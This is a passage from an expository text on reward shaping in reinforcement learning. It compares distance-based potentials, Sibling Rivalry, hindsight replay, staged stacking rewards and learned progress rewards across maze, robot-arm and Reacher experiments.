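A designer with a map can avoid the problem by measuring distance along the shortest open route. In the maze, that distance is 8 at the start and 11 at the dead end, and going right reduces it from the first step. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, compared the two kinds of distance as potentials in small square rooms from MiniGrid, a collection of simulated grid worlds. A line of wall or lava with a single opening crossed each room, and the layout changed every episode. Stepping into lava ended the episode with no reward. The agent saw only a patch of 7×7 or 5×5 cells and had no memory. It learned with PPO, a widely used algorithm that adjusts the policy directly in small steps, and each condition had ten runs of 3 million steps. The table shows the success rate averaged over all of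 training, where 1 would mean success from the beginning.

| Barrier and view | Sparse reward only | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7×7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Lava, 5×5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Wall, 7×7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Wall, 5×5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

In the lava rooms, the agent's main difficulty was finding the opening. The shortest-path potential helped a great deal, but the straight-line potential was no better than no shaping. With the larger view, 23% of final episodes under the straight-line potential ran out of time before the agent crossed the lava line, compared with 6% under the shortest-path potential. In the wall rooms, the unshaped agent already did well, and with the smaller view the straight-line potential made it reliably worse.

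These rooms are a mild test because the start and the goal are in opposite corners, so no layout forces the agent to move away from the goal unless it has already gone past the opening. In the two-corridor maze, the agent must start by moving away from the goal, so a straight-line potential should do more harm there.

The straight-line potential also led agents into lava more often early in training. The potentials are negative, and they must be zero where an episode ends, so stepping into lava earns a positive shaping reward. Halfway to the goal, that reward is about 0.5, while the best safe step earns about 0.12. Stepping into lava is still never the best policy, but an untrained agent hasn't learned this. With the larger view, 53% of episodes in the first 500,000 steps ended in lava under the straight-line potential, against 29% under the shortest-path potential and 22.5% with no shaping.

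With the shortest-path potential, the agent went round in loops and never learned the task in three of the ten runs in the wall rooms with the smaller view. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected the discount, which can reward an agent for lingering far from the goal, as it did with the bicycle's potential. They raised the potential by 1 so that lingering would bring a small penalty instead, but in two of ten new runs the agent still never learned. The cause is unknown. They suggest that an agent with such a small view may be unable to estimate values that depend on where it is on the map.

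Other experiments also favour route distance over straight-line distance, though they did not use exact potentials. *To the Max* tested dense rewards based on each distance in simulated mazes, and according to Khabibullaev and Dandekar, route distance worked better. They also cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2026) with drones flying at 9 metres per second, in which the success rate was 0% with straight-line distance and 43.75% with route distance.

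### Learning from the attempt that ended further away

In *Keeping Your Distance*, Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) looked for a remedy that doesn't need a map, since one is not always available. They started with a reward that depends only on where the episode ends. The agent receives 1 if it finishes at the goal, and otherwise the negative of its final distance from the goal, so reaching the goal is always the best outcome. In the two-corridor maze, the detour scores 1 and waiting at the wall scores −1, as long as the time limit allows the agent to complete the detour. But an attempt that ends at the far turn scores −5, so the local optimum at the wall remains.

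Trott and colleagues trained PPO with this reward in a 10-by-10 maze where the agent received only its own coordinates and the goal's. In all five runs, the agent settled in a corridor near the top of the maze and never reached the goal. The same happened in a U-shaped maze with a simulated four-legged robot.

Their remedy, Sibling Rivalry, works as follows:

1. The agent makes two attempts with the same policy, from the same start and towards the same goal.
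2. Each attempt treats the other's end point as a place to avoid. An attempt that reaches the goal scores 1. Any other scores minus its distance from the goal plus its distance from the other's end point, with a maximum of 0.
3. The agent always learns from the attempt that ended further from the goal. It learns from the closer one only if that attempt reached the goal or if the two ended within a set distance of each other.

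Suppose that in the two-corridor maze one attempt ends at the dead end and the other at the far turn in the upper corridor. The far turn is 5 from the goal and 5 from the dead end, so the attempt that ends there scores 0 instead of −5. If both attempts end at the dead end, each scores −1, so ending somewhere else is now better. When only one attempt ends at the dead end, it would also score 0, but the agent discards it, so it doesn't reinforce the habit of going there.

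The shaping disappears as the agent learns the task. Once one attempt reaches the goal, the goal also becomes the point the other attempt should avoid. The two distances, to the goal and to the point to avoid, then cancel, so a failed attempt scores 0, as it would under the original sparse reward.

With Sibling Rivalry, all five runs reached the goal in both mazes. Trott and colleagues also tried two methods that use only the sparse reward. With a curiosity bonus, which rewards the agent for reaching situations it can't yet predict, one of five runs reached the goal in the first maze and two in the second. With hindsight experience replay, which relabels a failed attempt as if its end point had been the goal, one of five runs reached it in the first maze and three in the second. Five runs per method is a small sample, but the contrast with the plain distance reward, which never succeeded,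 is clear.

They also found that a distance-based reward can trap an agent even when there are no walls. An agent moved around a 13-by-13 grid and switched cells on or off to reproduce a target pattern, and the distance was the number of wrong cells. The agent could reach the target without ever increasing this distance. But early in training it switched cells almost at random, and most of those changes made the pattern worse, so it soon learned not to switch any cells. A similar agent, rewarded for building a structure in the video game Minecraft, stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes. Sibling Rivalry overcame the problem in both tasks.

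The method needs tuning because the designer has to choose how close together two attempts must end for the agent to learn from both. In the 10-by-10 maze, the agent wandered with little progress when this threshold was too low and went back to the corridor at the top when it was too high. In simple U-shaped mazes, the range of good values shrank as the arms of the U got longer. Longer arms also make straight-line distance more misleading, so the method is hardest to tune where the designer most needs it. The method also requires complete episodes with a known goal and control over how each episode begins, although it worked in two tasks even when the paired attempts began from different places.

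### Potentials from the agent's own experience

Another approach is to let the agent produce the potential. *SLOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets the potential of a state to the agent's current estimate of the best return available from it, taken from a slowly updated copy of its value network. When the agent succeeds, the value of the goal spreads backwards along routes that the agent can travel. In a 10-by-10 grid with walls, the useful part of the shaped reward covered only the area around the goal after 10 rounds of training, and the whole grid after 100. In the two-corridor maze, the potential would spread from the goal along the lower corridor and through the opening, and the dead end would have the lowest potential.

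Successes are rare at first, so in an ordinary average the failures would outweigh them. Li and colleagues therefore train the value estimates to be slightly optimistic, weighting errors by 0.55 when an estimate is too low and by 0.45 when it is too high. These uneven weights preserve the influence of the few good results the agent has had, whereas the high starting values proposed by Koenig and Simmons send the agent to places it hasn't tried.

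On simulated robot-arm tasks from the ManiSkill3 collection, SLOPE reached an average success rate of 92%. MoDem, which SLOPE builds on, learns the sparse reward directly and reached 55%. A third method, which rewards hand-designed stages of each task, reached 74%. On a real arm, after about an hour of training, SLOPE pushed a cube to its target in 65% of 20 trials, compared with 15% for MoDem.

Li and colleagues also tested the potential and the optimism separately on two of the simulated tasks. Most of the gain came from the potential. The optimism mainly made learning faster on one task and raised final success on the other, but optimism stronger than 0.55 made the results worse.

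These results depended partly on demonstrations. In the main comparison, the agents received between 5 and 100 demonstrations of each simulated task, so they had examples of success from the start. A potential of this kind contains no information about where the goal is until some attempt has succeeded. SLOPE also learned some sparse tasks without demonstrations, while its underlying planner made almost no progress on them. But in a maze with a long detour and no demonstrations, the agent must still find the goal the first time without guidance from the potential.

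### When shaping rules out the right states

The narrowing of exploration that has so far seemed a defect is also why shaping works. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) point out that even the best general exploration method must visit every state at least once in the worst case. They prove that shaping can reduce the number of attempts an agent needs by ruling states out.

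Their algorithm takes from the designer a rough guess Ṽ(s) at the true value V*(s) of each state, meaning the highest return available from it. The condition on the guess is that for some number β of at least 1,

V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s) for every state s

The guess Ṽ(s) may be wrong, but βṼ(s) must never be lower than the optimal value V*(s). A stronger version of this condition also requires that Ṽ(s) not exceed V*(s). The algorithm gives the agent a bonus for trying actions it has seldom tried, and makes this bonus larger where the guess is higher. It also caps the agent's estimate of each state's value at βṼ(s).

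The cap lets the agent rule out states. If an action leads only to states with low caps, its value can't match what the agent could get by acting well, so the agent drops it after a limited number of tries. This also rules out every state that the agent could reach only through such actions. The main term in the bound on the agent's total losses then grows with the square root of the number of remaining states rather than all states. In one of the test mazes, the agent starts in the middle of a long corridor with the goal on the left, so a good guess lets it rule out the entire right half.

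The same reasoning goes wrong when the condition fails. In the two-corridor maze, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, the true value of every cell is 1 as long as enough time remains. If the designer guesses Ṽ = 1/(1 + distance), the estimated value is ½ at the dead end, ¼ at the start and ⅙ at the far turn.

The condition holds only if β is at least 6. Then every cap is at least 1, so the caps rule nothing out. A designer who wants more pruning might choose β = 2, which caps the far turn at ⅓ although its true value is 1. The algorithm then treats the step to the far turn as a bad action and prunes the whole lower corridor, including the goal.

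If the maze offers no other reward, the agent will return to the far turn once its bonuses elsewhere have shrunk, so the mistake only delays learning. But suppose the dead end holds a smaller reward of 0.5 that ends the episode. The caps let the agent value the walk to that reward at 0.5 but keep its estimate for the cell to the right of the start from exceeding 0.4, so it will choose the smaller reward. Even reaching the goal by accident wouldn't change this, because the caps stop the goal's value from spreading back to the start. This kind of pruning can therefore make the agent ignore the detour even after finding it, whereas potential-based shaping delays its discovery.

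Gupta and colleagues compared their algorithm with and without shaping in an open grid and two corridor mazes. Shaping reduced total losses in all three, and helped most where the guess could rule out a large irrelevant area. Making the guesses worse had little effect in the open grid until they were very bad. In the corridor mazes, where only a few paths led to the goal, poor guesses along those paths slowed learning considerably.

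However, they made each guess by multiplying the true value of a state by a random factor, so the guesses were noisy but had no consistent bias. Behind a wall, straight-line distance errs in the same direction across a whole region, and it undervalues the cells on the only route to the goal. A shortest-path distance avoids that error, but the designer must already know the way through the maze to compute it.

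## Robot arms that push and stack objects

Distance rewards mislead an agent in a maze because of the walls, but they can also fail on an open table. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm on three tasks. With their new method, the arm learned all three from a sparse reward. It learned none from the distance-based rewards they tried.

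The first task was to push a box to a mark on the table, much as in the Farama Foundation's *Push*. The second was to hit a puck so that it slid to a stop at a mark beyond the arm's reach. The third, pick-and-place, was to lift a box to a point in the air. The sparse reward was −1 for every step on which the object was away from its target and 0 otherwise.

The learning algorithm was DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), which adapts Q-learning to continuous movements. One neural network, the critic, estimates Q-values, and a second learns to choose actions with high estimated Q-values. On its own, DDPG learned none of the tasks from the sparse reward. With a bonus for visiting rarely seen states, it made some progress on sliding but none on the other two tasks. With hindsight experience replay, it solved all three almost perfectly.

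### How hindsight replay relabels a failed attempt

A push that misses one target would have been the right push for another. Suppose the target is at A, and the arm knocks the box to B, 12 cm away from it. Hindsight replay then works as follows:

1. The agent receives A as part of its input and makes its attempt. The box never reaches A, so every step earns −1.
2. The algorithm stores each step in a memory, with the state, target, action, reward and next state.
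3. It stores a second copy of each step with B in place of A, and recalculates the rewards. Steps that leave the box at B now earn 0.
4. The critic trains on random samples from both copies, and learns that these movements bring the box to B.
5. Both networks take the target as an input, so what they learn about B carries over to targets near B. Later attempts move the box to new places, which become new targets, until the agent can also reach A.

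The relabelling is sound because the target affects which actions the agent chooses but not how the box moves in response. It requires an off-policy algorithm such as Q-learning or DDPG, meaning one that can learn from actions chosen for a different purpose.

Andrychowicz and colleagues got their best results by giving each step four or eight extra targets, drawn from positions the object occupied later in the same attempt. Only this version solved the sliding task almost perfectly. With more than eight, the results got worse because too little of the training data kept its original targets.

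"Hindsight Experience Replay" also measured the gain from hindsight replay on a toy problem, in which the agent flips one bit at a time in a row of bits until the row matches a target pattern. Q-learning with a neural network solved rows of up to 13 bits. With hindsight replay, it solved rows of 50 bits, which have about 10¹⁵ possible patterns.

The method needs no knowledge of how to do the task, but the designer still chooses which part of the state counts as the goal and where attempts begin. Here the goal was the object's position, not its orientation or the arm's posture. The starting point matters because if the arm never touches the box, the box ends where it started, and the relabelled attempt earns 0 throughout but contains no information about pushing.

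Pick-and-place needed more help from the designer, who had to supply some easier cases. Andrychowicz and colleagues could train it only after they started half the attempts from a recorded state in which the gripper already held the box. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) left this out, and hindsight replay alone failed every time. Andrychowicz and colleagues later found that they didn't need the recorded state if the target was sometimes on the table and sometimes in the air.

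### Distance rewards on the same three tasks

Andrychowicz and colleagues then replaced the sparse reward with shaped ones of the form

r = λdᵖ − d′ᵖ

Here d is the distance from object to target before the step, d′ is the distance after it, and p is a power. The formula penalizes distance when λ = 0 and rewards reducing it when λ = 1. Other versions rescaled the distances, capped large ones, or added a term that drew the gripper towards the object. DDPG failed on all three tasks with every one of these rewards, with or without hindsight replay.

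The version with λ = 1 looks like potential-based shaping, but it lacks the discount, and there is no longer a task reward for it to preserve. Its discounted total over an endless attempt, with p = 1, is

(d₀ − d₁) + γ(d₁ − d₂) + γ²(d₂ − d₃) + … = d₀ − (1 − γ)(d₁ + γd₂ + γ²d₃ + …)

The last bracket is the total penalty under λ = 0. The two versions therefore rank policies in the same order, so trying both did not test two different objectives.

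Andrychowicz and colleagues offer two explanations for the failure. One is that the shaped rewards differ greatly from the measure of success. In the box tasks, an attempt succeeded if the box ended within 7 cm of the target, while the best shaped reward was the negative squared distance, −d′². Suppose the box starts 0.2 m from the target and an attempt lasts 50 steps. A policy that quickly nudges the box to 8 cm from the target and leaves it there gets a total reward of about −50 × 0.0064 = −0.32, and fails. A policy that spends 25 steps positioning the gripper and then delivers the box gets at most −25 × 0.04 = −1.0, and succeeds. A policy that delivers the box quickly gets more reward than either, so the best policy still does the task. But while the agent has only clumsy policies to choose from, those that fail can earn more reward than those that succeed.

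The other explanation is that shaped rewards penalize wrong moves and so discourage exploration. With a reward based on squared distance, a push that moves the box 5 cm in a random direction increases the squared distance to the target by an average of 0.05² = 0.0025 m², wherever the box started. An agent that can't yet aim therefore gets a higher average reward by leaving the box alone. Under the sparse reward, a bad push is penalized no more than not pushing, and the agent can learn from it using hindsight replay.

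Andrychowicz and colleagues found direct evidence for this second explanation when they saw some agents learn not to touch the box. Trott and colleagues trained agents to copy patterns and build in Minecraft, and those agents also stopped acting, for the same reason. The first explanation is plausible, but no experiment tested it separately.

Andrychowicz and colleagues concluded only that simple shaping, written without knowledge of the particular task, works poorly. They accepted that every problem has a good shaped reward, but thought finding it might sometimes be nearly as hard as programming the movements directly.

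The sparse reward did not guarantee a robust policy either. On a physical robot, the pick-and-place policy succeeded in two of five trials because it could not handle small errors in the estimated position of the box. This weakness came from training on perfect simulator measurements, not from the reward. After retraining with random errors of about 1 cm in its observations, the policy succeeded in all five trials.

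### When the dense reward did work

The failure of distance rewards depended on the set-up. In *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018) released a simple reaching task, revised versions of the three tasks, and several tasks for a simulated robot hand with 24 joints. They trained DDPG with sparse and dense rewards, each with and without hindsight replay, and ran every combination five times.

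DDPG learned the reaching task from both the sparse and the dense reward, with or without hindsight replay. On the other arm tasks, hindsight replay with the sparse reward did best, though hindsight replay also learned successfully from the dense reward. Without hindsight replay, DDPG usually learned more easily from the dense reward. On the hand tasks, hindsight replay worked significantly better with the sparse reward, and plain DDPG often learned nothing.

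Nearly the same arm tasks that could not be learned from any of the distance rewards tried in 2017 were learnable from a dense reward a year later. Plappert and colleagues don't explain the difference. The tasks had changed slightly, and the later runs collected experience on 19 processor cores instead of with 8 parallel workers. Either change might have mattered. The comparison also shows that the better reward depends on the algorithm, so a designer who tested rewards with plain DDPG would have kept the one that works less well with hindsight replay.

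Plappert and colleagues suggest that the sparse reward did better with hindsight replay partly because the critic only has to distinguish successful states from failed ones. With a dense reward, it has to approximate a complicated function of distances and rotations. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025) reports a related difficulty when one critic learns many tasks at once, because dense rewards vary from task to task in their distribution and in the size of the corrections they produce.

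The other reason is designer bias. A robot hand turning a block to a given orientation may do better to get a proper grip before rotating it. A dense reward for reducing the remaining rotation encourages the hand to start turning the block at once. The designer has assumed that every useful movement brings the block closer to its final orientation, but some useful movements only improve the grip.

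Plappert and colleagues present both reasons as beliefs and did not test them separately. The critic's difficulty would remain even if the dense reward favoured no particular strategy, so poor results with a dense reward are not enough to show that the designer's assumptions caused them.

Hindsight replay can introduce its own bias. Plappert and colleagues imagine an action that moves the agent to a random state and ends the episode. Relabelling would make this action look perfect every time, because whatever state the agent reached would become its goal. They had not seen this bias cause problems in practice.

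### Stacking one brick on another

Hand-written rewards for harder tasks had become elaborate by then. Andrychowicz and colleagues cited *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017), which used a reward with five carefully weighted terms. The task gave a simulated arm with three fingers 7.5 seconds to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The agent learned nothing when given only a sparse reward of 1 for stacked bricks.

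Popov and colleagues therefore rewarded stages of the task. The agent received 0.25 for the grasp when the brick was at least 3 cm above the table, since only a brick in the gripper should be that high. In one version, they measured height at the wrong point on the brick, and the agent earned the grasp reward by flipping the brick over.

The paper doesn't specify which point on the brick the reward measured, but the underside would explain the behaviour. When the brick is upside down, its underside is one brick's height above the table, although the arm has not lifted anything. If that height passes the threshold, the flip counts as a grasp. The designers reasonably assumed that a raised brick must be in the gripper, but a single point on the brick can rise without the whole brick being lifted.

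Two other versions failed. In one, the rewards for reaching and grasping produced a grip that was useless for stacking. In the other, the agent avoided stacking because it would lose the grasp reward before it received the stacking reward.

An example with made-up timings shows why an agent might not try to stack the brick. The agent collects these rewards at every step where the condition is met. Suppose it is holding the brick with 100 steps left. If it keeps holding, it earns 0.25 × 100 = 25. If it tries to stack, it earns nothing for the 10 steps it spends lowering the brick, then 1 on each of the remaining 90 steps if the attempt works. If a failed attempt earns nothing more, trying is worthwhile only when it succeeds more than 25/90, or about 28%, of the time. An agent early in training succeeds far less often, so it learns to keep holding the brick, although the best policy is to stack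 it.

The final reward had five parts. The assumptions in the last column are inferences from the rewards and from the failures above.

| Stage | Reward | What the designer assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching the brick | Rises from 0 to 0.125 as the fingers get closer | Getting closer always helps, from any direction |
| Fingers around the brick | 0.125 | A hand in this position is ready to grasp |
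| Brick at least 3 cm up | 0.25 | A raised brick is in the gripper, and any grip will do |
| Carrying the brick | Rises from 0.25 to 0.5 as the held brick nears its place | The arm should carry the brick directly, without putting it down to improve its grip |
| Bricks stacked | 1 | None beyond the task itself |

Popov and colleagues added the reward stages one at a time and trained ten agents on each version. With rewards for grasping and stacking only, the agents slowly learned to grasp. Adding a reward for having the fingers around the brick made this much faster, but the agents still got no further than grasping. They learned the whole task only when the reward also rose smoothly as the arm approached the brick and carried it. The best policies in the study stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions.

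Popov and colleagues also succeeded without the stages by changing where training attempts started. They ran an already trained controller for a random number of steps and started each attempt from the state it reached, so some attempts began with the bricks almost stacked. With these starts, every agent learned the full task from the sparse reward alone within a million steps. Starting some attempts with the brick in the gripper and the rest from the beginning was not enough.

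These starting states also reflect assumptions about how to do the task. The agent practises from positions on the controller's route, so it is likely to learn a similar one. But an agent that found a different way to stack the bricks would still earn the same reward.

### Progress rewards learned from demonstrations and successes

By 2025 and 2026, many researchers were training models to estimate a robot's progress instead of writing a reward for each stage by hand. Three examples show how differently these models can work.

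In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used about 3,400 hours of video of people and robots doing more than 350 everyday tasks. People marked the moments that divide each task into stages. The software then sampled the same number of frames from each stage and assigned them evenly spaced progress values, from 0 at the start of the task to 1 at the end. In a task with four stages, each stage counts as a quarter of the progress, however long it takes.

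From these examples, a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, learned to compare two moments in a task. If the second moment is further along, the model estimates what share of the remaining task the robot has completed. A move from 0.4 to 0.7 covers half of the remaining 0.6, so the correct estimate is 0.5. If the robot has gone backwards, the model estimates what share of the earlier progress the robot has lost. The system compares the current images with the previous ones, with the start and with the goal, then averages the three resulting estimates of progress.

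The system uses the averaged estimate as the potential in potential-based shaping, and adds a reward of 1 when estimated progress reaches 0.95. The model adapts to a new task with one demonstration. On eight real tasks for one or two robot arms, such as fitting a block onto pegs and folding a towel, the average success rate was 95.2% with this reward and 68.0% with a sparse reward. In simulation the final rates were almost equal, at 81.0% and 79.9%, but getting most of the way to the final rate took 395 attempts with the learned reward and 560 with the sparse reward. Training on the real robots began with 20 to 30 demonstrations, and a person corrected unsafe actions.

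Using plain progress differences instead of potential-based shaping cut success from 85.0% to 41.3% on three of the real tasks. The robots reached a good enough state and stayed there. Tan and colleagues attribute this to the discounted total reward, which depends on how long the agent spends at high progress, as it does for the 2017 reward with λ = 1.

The risk of dropping a part makes the problem worse. Suppose a robot has reached progress 0.9 near the end of an attempt. If it tries to finish, it has a 0.8 probability of reaching 1.0 and a 0.2 probability of dropping the part and falling back to 0.3, with no time to recover. The expected change in progress is 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.6 = −0.04, so a robot rewarded only for progress does better by waiting.

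Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, use no marked stages. Their system sorts the robot's attempts into successes and failures, and trains a classifier to tell from a single state and action which group it came from. If f is the classifier's estimated probability that a step came from a success, the reward is

r′ = r + λ log( f / (1 − f) )

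Here r is the sparse reward and λ is a small weight. The system limits the size of the logarithm. A step that is four times as likely to come from a success as from a failure has f = 0.8, so it gets a bonus of 0.14 at λ = 0.1. A step with f = 0.2 gets a penalty of the same size. The system adds new attempts to the success and failure groups throughout training, so the reward changes as the robot improves.

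On a WidowX arm, Tsao and colleagues started from a policy that had learned many tasks by imitation and trained it further on three: putting a toy ear of corn in a pot, opening a drawer, and covering a knife with a cloth. With the learned reward, the policy succeeded more than 80% of the time on all three. With the sparse reward, it improved much more slowly on one task and not at all on the other two. In simulation, the learned reward also helped π₀, a large general-purpose robot policy, reach 90% success in about half as many steps.

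Tsao and colleagues prove that any policy that is best under this reward is also best under the sparse one, provided actions have no random effects. Once success is impossible, the robot is in a state that no earlier successful attempt could have passed through, so it earns the minimum reward at every later step. A successful attempt earns at least the minimum at each step, plus 1 for success. The proof doesn't cover physical robots, because the same action can succeed once and fail the next time.

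In *Beyond Pixels*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) learn a reward from five demonstrations. Their software tracks points on the gripper, the object and the target, and records how these move relative to each other, so the reward should depend little on the colour of a box or the position of the camera. A language model then writes short programs that turn these movements into a progress score, and a search procedure tunes the numbers in each program. A program does well if its score rises during each demonstration and it identifies the stages correctly. The language model revises the best programs, and the winner becomes the potential in a shaping reward.

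Xu and colleagues tested the learned reward on a Franka arm, which also received 5 demonstrations of how to insert a peg and open a box, and 20 of how to unscrew a light bulb. After 20 minutes of training with the learned reward, the arm succeeded in all 20 trials of the first two tasks, while the sparse reward had produced no successes. After an hour, the arm succeeded in 9 of 20 light bulb trials with the learned reward. With the sparse reward, it succeeded in 8 of 20 peg trials and none of the trials for the other tasks. The same reward program also worked for two new boxes, with 18 and 17 successes out of 20.

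An hour is a short time to test a sparse reward. In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained four kinds of real robot from scratch on success signals alone, in two to three hours. Their results don't conflict with the Franka results because the tasks differ, but the Franka figures measure learning speed, not how well the arm could eventually perform with a sparse reward.

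All three experiments mainly compare learned rewards with sparse rewards and with other learned ones, so they don't show whether a learned reward trains a robot better than a carefully written dense reward. In simulation, Xu and colleagues rate a learned reward by how closely its ranking of attempts agrees with that of the hand-written dense reward that comes with each task. A learned reward can therefore score well by reproducing the designer's assumptions.

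### Where the designer's assumptions go

Learning a reward removes some sources of error, since nobody has to choose a point on a brick or balance five weights by hand. But the choice of demonstrations can also bias the reward. The best evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, who varied the demonstrations for a simulated lever-pulling task. When these covered the full range of object positions, the learned reward's ranking of attempts in shifted positions had a correlation of 0.92 with the standard ranking. The correlation fell to 0.71 with half the range and 0.17 with an eighth. In the original positions, it stayed near 0.9 throughout, so a designer who tested only there would not have noticed the problem.

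The quality of the demonstrations mattered less, up to a point. When three of the five were clumsy, the correlation in shifted positions was still 0.93, but it fell to 0.13 when all five were. The method can discount mistakes that appear in only some demonstrations, but not those common to all of them.

The order of the stages may be one such habit. Xu and colleagues warn that if every demonstration attaches the legs of a table in the same order, the learned reward will discourage other orders that work equally well. They also describe a peg that jams during insertion. The robot has to pull it partly out and try again at a new angle, but this lowers the progress score, so the reward penalises it. They present both cases as limitations of the method, not experimental results.

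If the guarantee for potential-based shaping holds, these penalties can't change which policy is best, but they can keep the robot from finding it, as in the two-corridor maze. The guarantee may not fully hold, though, because Xu and colleagues add credit for the highest progress reached so far. An attempt that lifts an object and then drops it therefore scores better than one that never lifts it. In episodic training, this can happen only if the potential isn't zero when the episode ends, which can change the best policy. Their proof avoids this problem by assuming the task never ends.

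*Robo-Dopamine* builds in the designer's assumptions through the stages it marks and the equal share of progress it gives each one. These assumptions can also affect the definition of success, because the learned model determines when the task is complete. Potential-based shaping then preserves the best policy under the model's definition of success, which may not match the real one. In a separate test, the model sorted 180 recorded attempts into successes, partial successes and failures, and misclassified 13 of them.

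The model is also less reliable on tasks unlike those in its training data. Without the one demonstration of the new task, success fell from 85.0% to 63.2%, and Tan and colleagues report that the model sometimes rewarded bad actions and penalised good ones. Their optional safeguard mostly ignores a new progress estimate when the comparison with the start disagrees with the comparison with the goal. This protects against false rewards in unfamiliar states, but a robot trying an unfamiliar but valid method would probably also get little credit for its progress, though no experiment tested this.

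Success visitation matching depends less on demonstrations, because its examples of success can come from the robot's own attempts. Tsao and colleagues compared it with a version whose only positive examples were successes collected before training. The fixed version learned less well on the simulated kitchen tasks, which suggests that updating the examples keeps early habits from limiting the robot. On two simpler simulated tasks with 200 demonstrations, a standard imitation method with fixed examples did as well as success visitation matching.

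Some narrowing probably remains, because the sparse reward is the same for all successful methods, while the classifier's bonus favours those that resemble earlier successes. The proof shows only that the best policy under the new reward will succeed, so other successful policies may no longer be among the best. In one simulated task, Tsao and colleagues found that the robot's movements quickly concentrated around the routes of successful attempts. This makes learning efficient, but they did not measure whether the robot missed better routes.

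Until the robot first succeeds, the classifier has no positive examples, and the robot has to rely on what its starting policy learned from human demonstrations. On one of the simulated kitchen tasks, that policy succeeded only 1% of the time, and the system collected 20 attempts before training. The chance that these included at least one success is about 18%.

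## Reaching a target with simulated and real robots

Reaching is simpler than pushing or stacking because the arm has no object to move. Vasan and colleagues, whose four robots learned from success signals alone, also used reaching in simulation to compare three rewards for the same goal. The arm learned fastest from the reward that gave the most guidance, but once trained, it reached the target sooner if its reward had been a constant −1 per step. The three set-ups also ended their episodes differently, which weakens the result as evidence against shaping.

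### Three rewards for one task

The task is Reacher, from the DeepMind Control Suite, a public collection of simulated control problems. A flat arm with two joints must quickly bring its fingertip to a round target at a random position and keep it there. The agent receives the fingertip's position and velocity and its offset from the target, and sets the torque at each joint. The hard version has a smaller target than the easy one.

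| Set-up | Reward at each step | End of the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding | 1 inside the target, otherwise −d, where d is the distance from fingertip to target | After 1,000 steps |
| Contact | 1 inside the target, otherwise 0 | After 1,000 steps |
| Minimum-time | −1 | When the fingertip reaches the target at almost zero speed |

The guiding reward adds a shaping term, the negative distance to the target, to the contact reward. The minimum-time reward is −1 at every step, so the agent can improve its return only by ending the episode sooner. Without discounting, the return is minus the number of steps taken.

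The minimum-time set-up also has a time limit, but the episode continues after time runs out. The arm moves to a new starting position, the target stays where it is, and the agent receives a penalty for the time the reset takes. With a limit of 100 steps and a reset penalty of 20, an agent that hits the limit three times and then reaches the target in 25 steps scores −3 × 120 − 25 = −385.

Vasan and colleagues trained all three set-ups with soft actor-critic (SAC), using the same settings and 30 independent runs for each. Like DDPG, SAC trains one network to estimate Q-values and another to choose actions. It also gives the agent a bonus for varying its actions, so that it keeps exploring.

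### The fastest learners were the slowest arms

Learning was fastest with the guiding reward and slightly slower with the contact reward. With the minimum-time reward, it was slower still and varied more between runs.

The order changed when Vasan and colleagues tested each finished policy for 500 episodes of 5,000 steps. The minimum-time policies reached the target about three times faster on the easy version and about twice as fast on the hard one. They also stayed inside the target longer, although their training episodes had always ended on arrival.

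When Vasan and colleagues scored the policies trained on the minimum-time task with the guiding reward, they matched the policies trained on that reward in the easy version and beat them in the hard one. Policies trained with the guiding or contact reward, however, scored poorly on the minimum-time task because they struggled to bring the fingertip almost to rest at the target.

Slow reaching was not the best policy under the guiding reward, because the slow policies did not score highest on it. A calculation with the discount factor used in training, γ = 0.99, supports the same conclusion. An arm that arrives after 20 steps and stays in the target collects a discounted total of about 81.8 from the reward of 1 per step, while an arm that takes 60 steps collects 54.7. If the fast arm averages a distance of 1 on the way, the distance penalty lowers its total by 18.2 to 63.6, which is still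 higher than the slow arm's total with no distance penalty at all. The agents trained on the guiding reward had therefore learned policies that were poor even when measured by that reward.

### How much of the gap comes from shaping

The guiding and contact set-ups have the same episodes and differ only in the distance term, so comparing them isolates the effect of shaping. When both were scored with the contact reward, the contact policies did as well as the guiding policies or slightly better. The distance term sped up learning but made little difference to the result. This is plausible here because no wall stands between the fingertip and the target.

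Most of the gap is therefore between the minimum-time policies and both of the others. Yet the contact and minimum-time rewards rank policies in almost the same order. For an arm that arrives after T steps and stays in the target, the discounted returns are:

- Contact: γᵀ / (1 − γ)
- Minimum-time: −(1 − γᵀ) / (1 − γ)

The first is larger by 1/(1 − γ), or 100, for any T. (The contact episode stops after 1,000 steps, but at this discount later rewards would add almost nothing.) Arriving ten steps sooner is therefore worth the same under both rewards, so a stronger incentive to arrive early cannot explain the faster arms.

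The training conditions differ in several ways that might explain the results, including how much practice the arm gets at reaching the target. In a 1,000-step episode, an arm that arrives after 50 steps spends the other 950 at the target, so only 5% of its experience is about getting there. A minimum-time episode ends on arrival and the next one begins with a new target, so almost all of the arm's experience is about reaching targets. The minimum-time task also requires the arm to arrive at almost zero speed, which probably explains why the minimum-time policies stayed in the target longer.

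The starting estimates may matter too. Estimates near 0 are optimistic when every step gives a reward of -1 and pessimistic under the contact reward. Optimistic estimates encourage exploration, as they did in the maze.

Vasan and colleagues did not test these differences one at a time, so their study is good evidence for the minimum-time set-up as a whole but does not show that the distance term made the other arms slow. A cleaner experiment would keep the minimum-time episodes and add the distance penalty to the −1 reward.

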